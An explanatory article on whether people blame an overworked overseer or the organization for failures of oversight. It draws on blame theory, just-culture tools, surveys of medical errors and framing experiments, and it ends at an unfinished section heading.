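# When people blame the organization, not the overloaded individual, for a failure of oversight

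## What it means to shift blame from an overloaded person to an organization

Many organizations rely on overseers, people whose job is to notice and stop errors or harms that other people or machines produce. They include nurses who watch monitors, air traffic controllers, and people who review the output of AI systems. Sometimes an organization gives an overseer an impossible workload, one that no competent person could complete to the required standard with the time and means available. The overseer then misses something and someone is harmed. Psychologists, safety researchers and lawyers have studied how people judge such failures, including when they hold the organization responsible instead of the overseer.

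In an invented case, a hospital's own staffing standard gives each nurse on a ward four patients. One night a colleague calls in sick, the managers find no replacement, and one nurse looks after eight. While she is restarting a drip in one room, a heart monitor sounds an alarm at the far end of the corridor. She reaches the patient six minutes later, too late to prevent brain damage.

The nurse's absence was a cause of the injury, since the patient would probably have recovered had she come at once. The gap in the roster and the patient's heart condition were also causes, though nobody would blame a heart condition. Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault, and an observer can accept that the nurse's absence contributed to the injury while thinking she did nothing wrong. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate or be punished, and it can fall on a party that observers do not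 blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence even if the employer was careful. If a court found the nurse negligent, the hospital might have to pay, but the payment would not show that anyone blamed the hospital.

A defendant can be liable for far more than its share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment on how mock jurors divide fault, illustrate this with a $100,000 injury for which a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich defendant and 98% on a poorer one. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect from that defendant the full $99,000 left after the victim's own share, even though the jury divided the fault the same way. They also cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an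 employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two figures, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

### Obligation and capacity

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe their path model of blame. An observer notices an event that violates a norm and decides whether an agent (a person or a group) caused it. The observer then judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the amount of blame depends on the agent's reasons. If not, observers blame the agent only if they think the agent should have prevented the harm (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm as well as being physically able to stop it.

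In the invented case, there is little doubt that the nurse was obliged to answer the alarms, because that is her job. But her workload undermined her capacity to do it, since she could not be in two rooms at once. Under the path model, an observer who accepts this should blame her little or not at all.

A nurse with eight patients will almost certainly miss some alarm sooner or later, but she might still have caught this one. An observer who looks only at those six minutes can always imagine her leaving the drip. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment by Creyer and Gürhan (1997) which suggests that imagining such alternatives affects blame. People blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the experimenters drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. An observer of the nurse might similarly think of her phoning for help, or refusing the assignment at the start of the shift.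 So even if the whole job was impossible, that may not settle whether she could have responded to this alarm.

The same two questions apply to the employer. Malle's *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* examines how people understand groups as agents and judge their conduct. The hospital has an obligation because it draws up the roster and wrote the standard of four patients. Citing Hamilton (1986), Malle and colleagues report that people place stronger duties to prevent harm on those higher in a hierarchy, and blame them more when harm occurs. Malle and colleagues add that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care, which would count against managers who knew that one nurse had eight patients.

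The hospital's capacity depends on what else its managers could have done that night. They might have hired an agency nurse or sent new patients elsewhere. If no nurse was available at any price and every nearby hospital was full, the hospital has much the same excuse as the nurse, and an observer may look further up, to whoever set the budget. For example, Taylor and Goodwin (2022), in *Culpability in healthcare failures*, describe commentators who answered their analysis of one English maternity scandal by pointing to underfunding and short staffing across the National Health Service. An upstream decision-maker is anyone whose earlier choice set the conditions under which the overseer failed. There may be several, each with a different degree of control.

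Malle and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the duty is obvious. Nguyen and colleagues offer a more recent test of how well the two questions predict what people decide. Their 199 American participants each read two stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligation and capacity, and then divided the fault in percentages. The researchers ranked a party highest among the unintentional causes if it had both an obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm, and lowest if it had neither. In 84% of the pairs they compared, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one. Shuffling the percentages at random would have produced 58%.

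The amounts were much harder to predict. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% expected by chance. The researchers had supplied a one-line description of each factor, so participants had little to disagree about. In the nurse's case, people could easily disagree about what she was able to do, so even the ordering might be less regular.

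### The person approach, the system approach and the substitution test

Safety researchers approach the same events differently, asking how errors arise and how to reduce them. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), described two approaches. Followers of the person approach attribute the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient to forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness. Their remedies include discipline, retraining and additional written procedures. Followers of the system approach assume that people will make errors even in the best organizations, and they try to find and change the conditions that provoke those errors.

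Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people at the scene. Others come from latent conditions, such as time pressure and understaffing, which result from decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. In the invented case, the unanswered alarm is the active failure and the thin roster is the latent condition. The ward may have run on that roster many times before without anyone coming to harm.

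Reason thought the person approach still dominated medicine, partly because blaming an individual is more emotionally satisfying than blaming an institution. He also thought that separating a worker's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility suited managers and was legally more convenient, at least in Britain. More than two decades later, Taylor and Goodwin still saw the search for accountability focus on individual practitioners. They trace this partly to medical school, where students learn that they alone are responsible for their actions, whatever their organization is like. Surveys have found the American public similarly ready to hold individuals responsible.

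Reason wrote that the management decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. His argument for the system approach therefore stops short of blaming organizations. Someone can accept that the roster explains the missed alarm and still blame neither the nurse nor the people who drew up the roster. Whether the managers were at fault also depends on what they owed the patients and what they could have done.

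Reason also thought that some errors deserve blame. He cited a finding that people judged about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance to be blameless, which leaves about 10% that they did not. Staff will report their mistakes only if they trust the organization to tell blameless acts from blameworthy ones, so he called for a "just culture", in which people agree on where to draw that line.

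One common way of finding that line is the substitution test. According to *Consequences 7*, a page from an online guide to just culture decisions, Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at the airline Aer Lingus, proposed it in 1995. The people judging an incident imagine someone from the same work area, with comparable qualifications and experience, in place of the person involved. They then consider how that substitute would have behaved, given how events unfolded and looked at the time. In the nurse's case, the substitute also has eight patients and a drip to restart. The test would not remove blame for her heavy workload if it compared her with a colleague who had four patients.

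The substitution test is now part of official policy. England's National Patient Safety Agency built an incident decision tree around Reason's work, which NHS England's *A just culture guide* later replaced. A newer document has since replaced that guide, according to the Social Partnership Forum's *Creating just and learning culture*. Ireland's health service, the HSE, uses a substitution test in nearly the same words in its *Just culture guide*.

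NHS England's *Being fair tool*, the current English version, is for the rare incident that raises concerns about one person's conduct or fitness to practise. Reviewers consider whether peers with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, they go back to examining the wider system, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If not, or if they are unsure, they check the person's training, background and supervision. Workload is directly relevant at a later step, when reviewers ask whether the relevant protocol was workable. For example, a nurse with four patients may be able to follow a rule to answer every alarm within a minute, but may not be able to with eight.

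A good result on the substitution test would protect the nurse from her employer, but it would not lead to a finding that the hospital was at fault, because the purpose of the next step is learning. The reviewers come from the patient safety and workforce teams of the same hospital that set the workload. The tool also does not bind anyone outside the hospital, and NHS England instructs staff to refer an incident to the police if they suspect that a crime contributed to a death or to life-changing harm.

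### Less blame for the nurse, more for the hospital, or both

Suppose observers hear about the missed alarm and then receive a workload cue, meaning information that the workload was impossible. Here the cue is the hospital's own standard of four patients. Observers might blame the nurse less without changing their opinion of the hospital, or they might think worse of the hospital but blame the nurse just as much. Blame shifts from the nurse to the hospital only if the same cue lowers blame for her and raises it for the hospital, a result called redirected blame.

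Whether researchers can tell these results apart depends on how they measure blame. They can ask people to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, or to divide 100% of the blame between the parties. The invented figures below show the same four sets of opinions both ways. Each share is that party's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings.

| Observers' opinion | Nurse, rated 0–100 | Hospital, rated 0–100 | Nurse's share | Hospital's share |
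|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workload cue | 80 | 40 | 67% | 33% |
| Nurse's blame falls | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Hospital's blame rises | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| Blame moves from nurse to hospital | 40 | 80 | 33% | 67% |

The two middle rows both come out at 50–50 when blame is measured in shares. Yet in one, observers blame the nurse half as much as before, while in the other they blame her just as much and now blame the hospital too. When a survey asks people to divide blame between only two parties, anything that lowers one share must raise the other, so any change in the shares will look like redirected blame. Separate ratings let people blame both parties fully, at 100 each, or blame neither.

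People don't always use that freedom. Nordbye and Teigen (2014), in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*, review earlier work in which responsibility ratings for two partners tended to add up to about 100%, even without instructions to make them do so. With more than two people, this pattern broke down unless raters had a fixed number of points to distribute. In their own study, 30 Norwegian students rated responsibility for possible results of the world title match on scales from 0 to 10. The averages were 5.93 for Magnus Carlsen and 4.57 for Viswanathan Anand. Together, these add up to 10.5, slightly more than one full scale, before counting any responsibility the students gave to the support teams, local conditions or chance.

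These judgments are about teamwork and chess, so they may not carry over to cases in which patients are injured. But they suggest that people who rate only a nurse and a hospital could divide a fixed amount of blame between the two, even when they rate each on a separate scale. Adding a third party, such as a surgeon, might make them less likely to do this.

Dividing fault into shares is appropriate in court, where the compensation has to add up to the loss. But each party's share depends on who else is on the list. Nguyen and colleagues had participants divide fault among a victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the system's user and the system itself. They then told participants that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again. Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript had first given the same shares: 10% to the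 victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. One moved the system's 15% to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user.

The victim's share rose by 15 points even though that third participant had learned nothing new about the victim's conduct. On a $100,000 loss, under a rule that deducts the victim's share of fault, the victim would receive $15,000 less. Participants had assigned the AI system some fault in 97 of their answers, and in 71 of these at least part of that fault shifted to the victim or the user instead of the company. Proportional scaling accounts for much of this, but in 26 of the 95 answers where the researchers could correct for it, the victim's or the user's share still rose by more than scaling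 accounts for. Leaving the hospital off a survey's list of options could inflate the nurse's share in the same way.

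## How Americans divided blame among a surgeon, a nurse and a hospital

The Kaiser Family Foundation/Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical Errors* (2002) reports a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,207 American adults, conducted between April and June of that year. Respondents first chose whether individuals or institutions were the more important cause of medical errors, and later rated a surgeon, a nurse and a hospital separately. In a parallel survey, 831 practising physicians answered most of the same questions by mail or online.

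The 2002 surveys came three years after *To Err Is Human*, a report on hospital errors from the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government. According to KFF's *Five Years After IOM Report On Medical Errors* (2004), the institute had concluded that the main cause was the health system itself, not the performance of individual doctors and nurses. The surveys give some idea of how far the public and physicians shared this system approach.

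### Overwork in general

Interviewers read the public a list of eleven possible causes of preventable errors that do serious harm and asked how important each was. Doctors not having enough time with patients ranked highest, with 72% calling it very important, followed by overwork, stress or fatigue among health professionals at 70%. Sixty-five percent said the same of too few nurses, 54% of poor training and 47% of uncaring professionals. Yet when the same people were asked which was the more important cause of such errors, 55% chose "mistakes made by individual health professionals" and 38% chose mistakes made by the institutions where those professionals work.

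At least a quarter of the sample must have given both answers, because 70% and 55% add up to 125%. These people weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since someone may believe that tired nurses make more mistakes and still count each mistake as the nurse's own. People could also call every cause on the list very important, whereas in the choice they had to pick one. "Mistakes made by institutions" may suggest a lost record or a broken machine. A thinly staffed ward might not sound like a mistake, particularly to someone who thinks the hospital couldn't afford more nurses.

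The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. People chose between individuals and institutions before they were given the list of causes, which included overwork and nurse shortages. Both questions were also about causes, not blame. The 55% figure is therefore fairly weak evidence that the public blames individuals.

Physicians most often rated the same two staffing problems as very important causes: too few nurses (53%) and overwork (50%). No other cause reached 40%. But they chose individuals over institutions by 55% to 43%, so their inside knowledge of hospitals had little effect on that answer.

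The public and physicians disagreed much more about remedies. Among the public, 74% thought that requiring hospitals to develop systems for avoiding errors would be very effective, compared with 55% of physicians. The figures were 69% and 51% for hiring more hospital nurses, and 50% and 3% for suspending the licences of professionals who make errors. Many members of the public seem to have wanted both better working conditions and punishment.

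### A surgeon, a nurse and an overlooked allergy

Interviewers then described a case. A 67-year-old man goes to hospital for surgery, and his medical record notes an allergy to an antibiotic. The surgeon misses the note and orders that antibiotic for the end of the operation. A hospital nurse gives it to him. In the version 603 people heard, the man wakes up with a rash, the staff notice the mistake and stop the drug, and he recovers fully. In the version the other 604 heard, he wakes up gasping for air and dies.

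People then said whether the surgeon, the nurse, the patient and the hospital each had a lot of responsibility for the error, a little or none. Across both versions, 91% assigned a lot to the surgeon, 56% to the hospital, 50% to the nurse and 13% to the patient. These figures add up to 210%, so people weren't dividing up a fixed amount, and the average person assigned a lot of responsibility to about two of the four parties.

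The separate ratings also complicate the earlier preference for blaming individuals. Respondents blamed the surgeon far more than the hospital, but they blamed the nurse slightly less than the hospital. A question that groups surgeons and nurses together as individual health professionals can't show this difference.

The surgeon made the original error, and the nurse failed to catch it. The nurse acted partly as an overseer, because comparing the order with the record before giving the drug can reveal the mistake. But the nurse also gave the patient the drug. Someone who only watches a monitor or reviews decisions that others carry out does less to bring about the harm, so observers might hold that person less responsible than they held the nurse.

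The hospital does nothing in the story, but more than half the public gave it a lot of responsibility. Some may have thought that a well-run hospital would have a way to stop a drug order that conflicts with a recorded allergy. Of the people who held the hospital at least a little responsible, 96% thought it should have to develop systems to avoid similar errors. Others may have meant only that an employer must answer for its staff, which is closer to liability than to blame. The survey did not separate these two meanings of "responsibility".

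The case also gives no information about workload, such as how many patients the nurse had, how long the surgeon had been working or whether the hospital was short of staff. Some people may have imagined an overworked nurse, since the interviewer had asked about overwork and nurse shortages only minutes before. Even so, half of the respondents gave the nurse a lot of responsibility. To test whether an impossible workload would have lowered that figure, the researchers would have needed another version in which the nurse had, say, twice the usual number of patients.

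### When the patient died

The researchers varied the outcome, and the table compares the two versions. The lawsuit figures for each party cover only the people who held that party at least a little responsible, because nobody else answered the questions about lawsuits.

| | Public, patient recovers | Public, patient dies | Physicians, patient recovers | Physicians, patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
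| Surgeon has a lot of responsibility | 89% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Nurse has a lot of responsibility | 52% | 48% | 81% | 82% |
| Hospital has a lot of responsibility | 55% | 57% | 42% | 48% |
| Surgeon should be sued | 31% | 70% | 4% | 55% |
| Nurse should be sued | 15% | 25% | 3% | 45% |
| Hospital should be sued | 26% | 51% | about 2–5% | 38% |

The range in the bottom row, roughly 2% to 5%, is an estimate based on the remaining numbers. The published table for physicians whose patient recovered repeats the figures for both versions combined, apparently by mistake.

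The patient's death barely changed how much responsibility the public gave the surgeon, nurse or hospital. The largest shift was four points, which could easily be chance with about 600 people hearing each version. The surgeon's rating had little room to rise, since 89% chose the top answer even when the patient recovered, but the nurse's and hospital's ratings could have risen much further. When the patient recovered, 41% gave him at least a little responsibility himself, compared with 32% when he died.

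Support for suing the surgeon more than doubled, and support for suing the hospital almost doubled. Support for suing the nurse rose by ten points.

One possible explanation is that people see a lawsuit as a way to get compensation. A bereaved family can claim far more than a man who has recovered from a rash. If so, someone could support a lawsuit over the death but not the rash without blaming the surgeon any more for the death.

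But support also rose for penalties that compensate nobody. The share of the public who wanted to suspend the surgeon's licence rose from 23% to 51%, and the share who wanted to suspend the nurse's rose from 13% to 30%. Support for a government fine rose from 51% to 67% for the surgeon and from 47% to 57% for the hospital, but only from 30% to 34% for the nurse. In both versions, the surgeon and the nurse made the same mistakes and had the same duty and chance to prevent them. Many people apparently wanted a harsher punishment because the result was worse, even though they did not see the staff as more responsible for the error.

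People gave the nurse and the hospital similar responsibility ratings but wanted different penalties for them. After the death, 51% of those who held the hospital responsible wanted it sued, compared with 25% of those who held the nurse responsible. That is about 44% and 21% of everyone who heard this version, assuming nobody wanted to sue a party they held blameless. But more people wanted to suspend the nurse's licence (30%) than to take away the hospital's accreditation (18%). Respondents were not asked why, but they may have looked to the hospital for money because it can pay, or they may have thought that closing it would hurt other patients.

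Respondents did not have to act on these answers, and few patients sue. In the 2002 survey, 6% of people who had experienced an error in their own or a relative's care had sued the professional. In 2004, KFF reported a figure of 14% among people who had experienced an error with serious consequences.

### Physicians were harder on the nurse

Physicians agreed with the public about the surgeon, but 81% of them gave the nurse a lot of responsibility, compared with 50% of the public. Fewer physicians held the hospital heavily responsible, 45% compared with 56% of the public.

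Physicians may have known more about the nurse's job. Someone who knows that nurses are supposed to check for allergies will see a clear duty the nurse failed to carry out, whereas a layperson may see a nurse following a surgeon's orders. Physicians may also prefer to share responsibility with nurses, but they don't appear to have protected the surgeon, since 93% of them gave the surgeon a lot of responsibility. The researchers did not survey a separate sample of nurses, who might have said more about the conditions in which they check orders.

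Physicians should be better than the public at judging what a competent colleague would have done, as the substitution test requires, though they are not the nurse's peers. Here they assigned the nurse more responsibility than the public did, but they had no information about the nurse's workload. Their knowledge of clinical work might make them more lenient if they learned that the nurse had too many patients to check every order.

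Physicians also distinguished more sharply than the public between lawsuits and other penalties. When the patient died, 55% of physicians who held the surgeon responsible supported a lawsuit, as did 45% of those who held the nurse responsible, but only 8% would have suspended either one's licence. This fits the idea that they saw a lawsuit mainly as compensation for the family. The public's support for a lawsuit was much closer to its support for ending a career. *Mea Culpa* (Weinberg, 2003), an editorial in a dermatology journal, repeats the researchers' finding that the public and many physicians supported sanctions against individuals. The details suggest that the two groups often had different sanctions in mind.

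### Errors that people had experienced themselves

The researchers also asked about real errors, not just the fictional allergy case. In the 2002 survey, 42% of the public reported a preventable error in their own or a relative's care. Thinking of the most recent one, 81% of these people gave the doctors a lot of responsibility, 43% the institution and 25% the nurses. Among physicians who had experienced an error as patients or relatives, 22% gave the institution a lot of responsibility. When physicians described a serious error they had seen at work during the past year, 35% gave the institution a lot of responsibility and 42% the nurses. Physicians may have been more able to notice an institution's failings at work, but the errors were probably different too, since those seen at work had all done serious harm.

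An older survey allows a more direct comparison between how people explain errors in general and how they explain a particular one. For the National Patient Safety Foundation's *Public Opinion of Patient Safety Issues* (1997), interviewers asked 1,513 American adults to name the main cause of medical mistakes in their own words. The most common answers were carelessness or negligence (29%) and staff who were overworked, hurried, stressed or too few (27%). The interviewers later asked the 639 people who had been involved in a mistake, personally or through a friend or relative, what could have led to it. In this group, 29% named carelessness, but only 8% named overwork.

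The drop does not prove bias. Suppose everyone believed that overwork caused 30% of mistakes and that no other cause was as common. Everyone would name it as the main cause in general, but they should name it in only about 30% of actual cases. Yet the same reasoning applies to carelessness, which did not drop. Also, only part of the sample answered the second question, and its wording invited people to name several factors, which if anything should have raised the figures.

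A more likely reason is that patients and relatives see the doctor or nurse who makes the mistake but seldom see the staff roster. An overloaded nurse who rushes past a patient can look careless. The foundation's report similarly suggested that overwork may have a large effect on how careless staff appear. When interviewers asked how the mistake could have been prevented, 27% said the caregiver should have been more conscientious or thorough. No answer common enough to have its own category was about staffing.

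People with experience of a mistake were, however, more than twice as likely as others to think that hospital and clinic administrators had a negative effect on patient safety (25% versus 11%). They may have distrusted administrators in general without connecting them to the mistake they knew about.

### Did opinion change by 2017?

Americans still saw overwork as a general cause of errors. In the 2004 survey of 2,012 adults, 74% called workload, stress or fatigue a very important cause, and 69% said the same of too few nurses.

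The next large survey seems at first to show a big change in how people explained particular errors. *Americans’ Experiences with Medical Errors and Views on Patient Safety* (2017), by NORC and the IHI/NPSF Lucian Leape Institute, surveyed 2,536 adults, mostly online. Those who had experienced an error, in their own care or that of someone close to them, marked which of 23 listed factors could have led to it. Of this group, 49% marked overworked, stressed, distracted or tired staff. The 1997 figure was 8%.

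But in 2017 people only had to recognize the factors, which in 1997 they had to think of themselves. The other figures also rose, with poor training going from 14% to 58% and poor communication, which in 2017 meant communication among providers, from 12% to 47%. In 1997, 29% mentioned carelessness, and in 2017, 69% marked providers who did not pay attention to detail. Overwork rose more steeply than these, so opinion may have shifted somewhat, but the surveys aren't enough to confirm this because the format, the wording and the means of contact all changed.

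People marked seven factors on average, and only 5% marked just one. NORC and the IHI/NPSF Lucian Leape Institute took this as a sign that people trace errors to several systemic problems and not to "a few bad apples". That reading seems too generous, since people who blame individuals could also mark many factors. The four most common factors were providers who did not pay attention to detail, did not listen, were poorly trained or said that nothing was wrong when something was. The report counts inattention and poor training as failures of institutional support, but a patient who marks "do not pay attention to detail" could just as well mean that the doctor was careless.

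The 2017 survey also asked all participants who has a responsibility for ensuring a patient's safety. Nearly all (94%) named doctors, nurses and other providers, the highest figure for any group, and 89% named hospital leaders and administrators. Comparing these figures with the 50% and 56% from the allergy case can't show whether the public had become more willing to hold hospitals responsible, because the 2017 question was about duties in general, before anything has gone wrong. In the path model's terms, it measured obligation rather than blame. For example, 85% also named patients themselves, and hardly anyone would take that to mean that 85% of Americans blame patients for medical errors.

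That survey's closest measure of blame was a question about why people had reported an error. Prevention was a major reason for 76%. For 31%, a major reason was to punish the person responsible or have them recognized as unsafe, and for 22% it was to do the same to the organization. These figures cover only people who made a report, and they don't show how those people would have reacted to evidence of an impossible workload.

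Newer polling adds little to these results. The closest recent poll appears to be YouGov's *Experiences with Health Care* (2024), which surveyed 1,201 American adults. Of these, 4% said doctors are held legally liable too often, 25% said about the right amount and 48% said not often enough. YouGov also listed 19 kinds of misconduct or failure, from practising without a licence to giving a late diagnosis, and asked how often doctors are held liable for each. All 19 were things a doctor does or fails to do, and YouGov did not ask about workload or hospitals' liability.

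## Experiments that describe an error as one person's or as the system's

In the 2002 survey, interviewers described the allergy error as involving one surgeon, one nurse and one patient. A journalist could instead report the same error as one of thousands that happen in hospitals every year, citing national figures and quoting safety experts. Researchers call this choice of emphasis framing. If framing alone could shift blame from a nurse to a hospital, journalists and lawyers would have a lot of influence over whom people blame, even when nobody disputes the facts.

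### Episodic and thematic news

Research on this question began with television news. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic stories, which present an issue through a particular event, often one person's experience, from thematic stories, which give background, usually with statistics (summarized in Springer and Harwood, 2023). An episodic report on poverty might follow a father who has lost his job, while a thematic report might give the number of factories that have closed in his region.

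Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argued that American television relied on episodic stories, which led viewers to hold private individuals rather than the government responsible for problems such as poverty and terrorism. In an earlier article, *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, participants from Suffolk County, New York, answered questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. Iyengar separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. This distinction also applies to medical errors. For example, someone may think that a nurse caused an error but that only the hospital can prevent the next one.

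It is hard to change a story's framing without also changing its facts. A viewer who learns that most local factories have closed has good reason to think better of the unemployed father. Readers who learn that the hospital's standard is four patients per nurse can use it to judge the nurse's workload, and they may blame the nurse less because of that fact, however the journalist presents it. To test framing alone, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only the emphasis.

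Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* also covered topics very different from a missed alarm: crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair. When viewers look beyond the individual in such cases, they are likely to think of the government, but after a hospital error they would have to think of an employer, or of a manager whose name they may never learn.

### Pang's four news stories about medical errors

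*Emotional reactions to news coverage of medical errors* (Pang, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, applied Iyengar's distinction to hospitals. In the study, 245 students each read one of four mock articles designed to look like pages from the USA TODAY website. The articles shared two paragraphs of facts about medical errors. The rest of each article was either episodic or thematic, and aimed to provoke either anger or fear.

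The episodic articles were about Carol Smith, a patient harmed by a medical error. In the anger version, she was outraged that the staff responsible had gone unpunished. In the fear version, she was afraid of going to hospital again and worried that others would be harmed unless the system improved. The thematic articles replaced her with statistics and a quotation from the head of a patient advocacy group. Their anger version reported how many doctors had kept their licences after errors, and their fear version explained how communication breakdowns lead to mistakes. Both versions cited a survey in which 85% of respondents were described as "outraged" in the anger version and worried in the fear version.

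The students then rated health providers who make errors on five qualities, including honesty and reliability, and gave their opinions of various policies. The type of article, episodic or thematic, made no clear difference to any of these answers. Differences as large as those Pang found would arise by chance about 59% of the time for attitudes to providers, 77% for support for punishing individual professionals, and 71% for support for remedies such as better training.

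Students who read an anger story rated providers lower on average than those who read a fear story (2.68 versus 2.94 on a five-point scale). The anger group was also more supportive of lawsuits, licence suspensions and fines (3.78 versus 3.50). Support for remedies was about the same in both groups.

Pang attributes these differences to anger, partly because students who reported more anger also supported more punishment. But in the anger stories, the people responsible for errors had also escaped punishment, which could by itself persuade readers that doctors deserve harsher penalties. An experiment by Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock suggests that this detail matters. They angered people with a serious crime and then asked them to judge unrelated harmful acts. The anger affected those judgments only if the criminal had gone unpunished, even though people were just as angry when the criminal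 was punished.

Pang's results don't rule out a small effect of framing. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only a 34% chance of detecting a small one. It also had no neutral article for comparison, so the anger stories may have made readers more hostile to providers, or the fear stories may have made them less hostile. The fear stories did not produce noticeably more fear than the anger stories. The participants were communication students earning course credit, and their views may differ from those of patients or jurors.

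A bigger problem is that Pang's episodic stories focused on the patient, not on the doctor or nurse who made the mistake. Readers may feel sorry for the patient, Carol Smith, without learning anything about the person who harmed her. A story about an exhausted nurse could affect them very differently.

The thematic anger story didn't follow the system approach either, because it criticized the system for being too lenient with bad doctors. A reader who fully accepted it might want more punishment. The thematic story about communication breakdowns was much closer to James Reason's ideas, but Pang found no sign that it made readers view providers more favorably than Carol Smith's frightened account did.

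Pang also writes that angry participants saw errors as mainly the fault of individuals, but the questionnaire measured their opinion of providers, not whom they blamed. It had no measure of blame for the hospital. Only one of the four items on the scale for supporting remedies was about organizations, and it would require hospitals to develop systems for preventing errors. The other three were about the training or competence of professionals. Pang also asked about hiring more nurses, but dropped that item from the final scale after a statistical analysis of which answers went together.

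### The Ohio State mock malpractice trial

*Malpractice Judgments*, a thesis from Ohio State University, came closer to measuring blame. Participants watched a film clip that put them in an angry, sad or neutral mood. They then read a malpractice case in which a patient died, and said who or what was at fault and how much punishment each person or system deserved.

Overall, participants blamed the personnel for the death more than they blamed problems with the system. The film clips had no significant overall effect on this, but sad participants assigned the personnel less punishment than participants in a neutral mood did. Similarly, in the 2002 survey, the patient's death made people want harsher penalties but barely changed how much responsibility they gave each party. Both results suggest that something can affect how harshly people want to punish an error without affecting whom they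 blame for it.

This experiment can't show whether describing the error as the system's would have changed whom participants blamed, because the researchers varied participants' moods, not the case they read. The preference for blaming personnel could also be specific to that case. If it described a doctor's mistake in detail and mentioned staffing only briefly, participants would have had more evidence against the doctor. The lack of an effect from anger may not mean much, because if Goldberg and colleagues are right, a film clip that made people angry would affect their judgments only if the wrongdoer escaped punishment.

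Pang's study and the Ohio State experiment are both student theses, and neither seems to have been directly replicated. Neither provides good evidence that describing an error as the system's lowers blame for an individual.

### Individual frames and system frames

A more recent debate is about whether attention to individuals reduces support for changing the system. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, use "i-frame" for the view that social problems can be solved by changing individual behaviour, and "s-frame" for the view that the rules and institutions have to change. Both behavioural scientists had long worked within the i-frame, but they came to think this was a mistake, partly because interventions such as reminders and default options had achieved little. They also thought the i-frame drew attention and support away from larger reforms, and that companies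 opposed to those reforms promoted it for this reason.

If a nurse misses an alarm, retraining the nurse is an i-frame response and hiring more nurses is an s-frame response. If Chater and Loewenstein are right, a hospital that announces the retraining could weaken demands for more staff.

The early evidence for this effect, known as crowding out, came from climate policy. In Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, about 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. Support fell to 55% when they could also enrol households in green energy plans by default, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The same effect appeared among graduates of a public policy school, most of whom wrongly believed that the default would reduce emissions more than the tax would. The experiment tested which policies people chose and did not measure whom they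 blamed for climate change.

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, did measure responsibility, in two experiments with 1,800 participants covering climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual policies were more likely to propose similar ones and to hold individuals rather than organizations responsible for solving the problem. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

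A later paper, *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), did not find this effect. In its first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. One group saw eight policies aimed at individuals and two systemic ones, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw five of each. In the second experiment, 624 members of the Australian public rated eight individual policies, rated eight systemic ones or took a science quiz. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in their support for systemic policies or in how much more responsible they held the government than individuals. The mix of policies accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any of the main answers.

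Ghasemi and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. In *Costly Distractions*, participants had to come up with their own policies before they rated responsibility, which may have led them to repeat the kind of policy they had just seen. Americans may also be more likely than Australians or Iranians to assume that supporting one kind of policy means giving up the other. The new experiments suggest that crowding out depends on the details of the task or the audience, but they don't show that the earlier results were wrong, because they didn't exactly replicate the earlier experiments.

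They measured responsibility by subtracting each person's rating of individuals from the same person's rating of the government. Like shares of blame, this difference can't show which of the two ratings changed.

Some philosophers doubt that the two frames compete. Madva, Brownstein and Kelly argue that they are ways of looking at a policy, and that every policy has both an individual and a structural side. For example, a hospital rule that two nurses must check each dose changes the system but also gives each nurse a new duty. Many Americans in the 2002 survey apparently saw no conflict either, since they favoured both hiring more nurses and suspending licences.

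These experiments provide some evidence that a system frame can change which policies people support and whom they expect to solve a problem, though the effect is unreliable. They don't show that it lowers blame for the person who made an error or raises blame for that person's employer. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts about the nurse with eight patients, in an article that opens with the nurse for one group and with the roster for the other. Both groups would then rate separately how much they blame the nurse and the hospital. Experiments that change the facts themselves, such as what the person could have done, provide more direct evidence about blame.

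### Should a system explanation remove responsibility?

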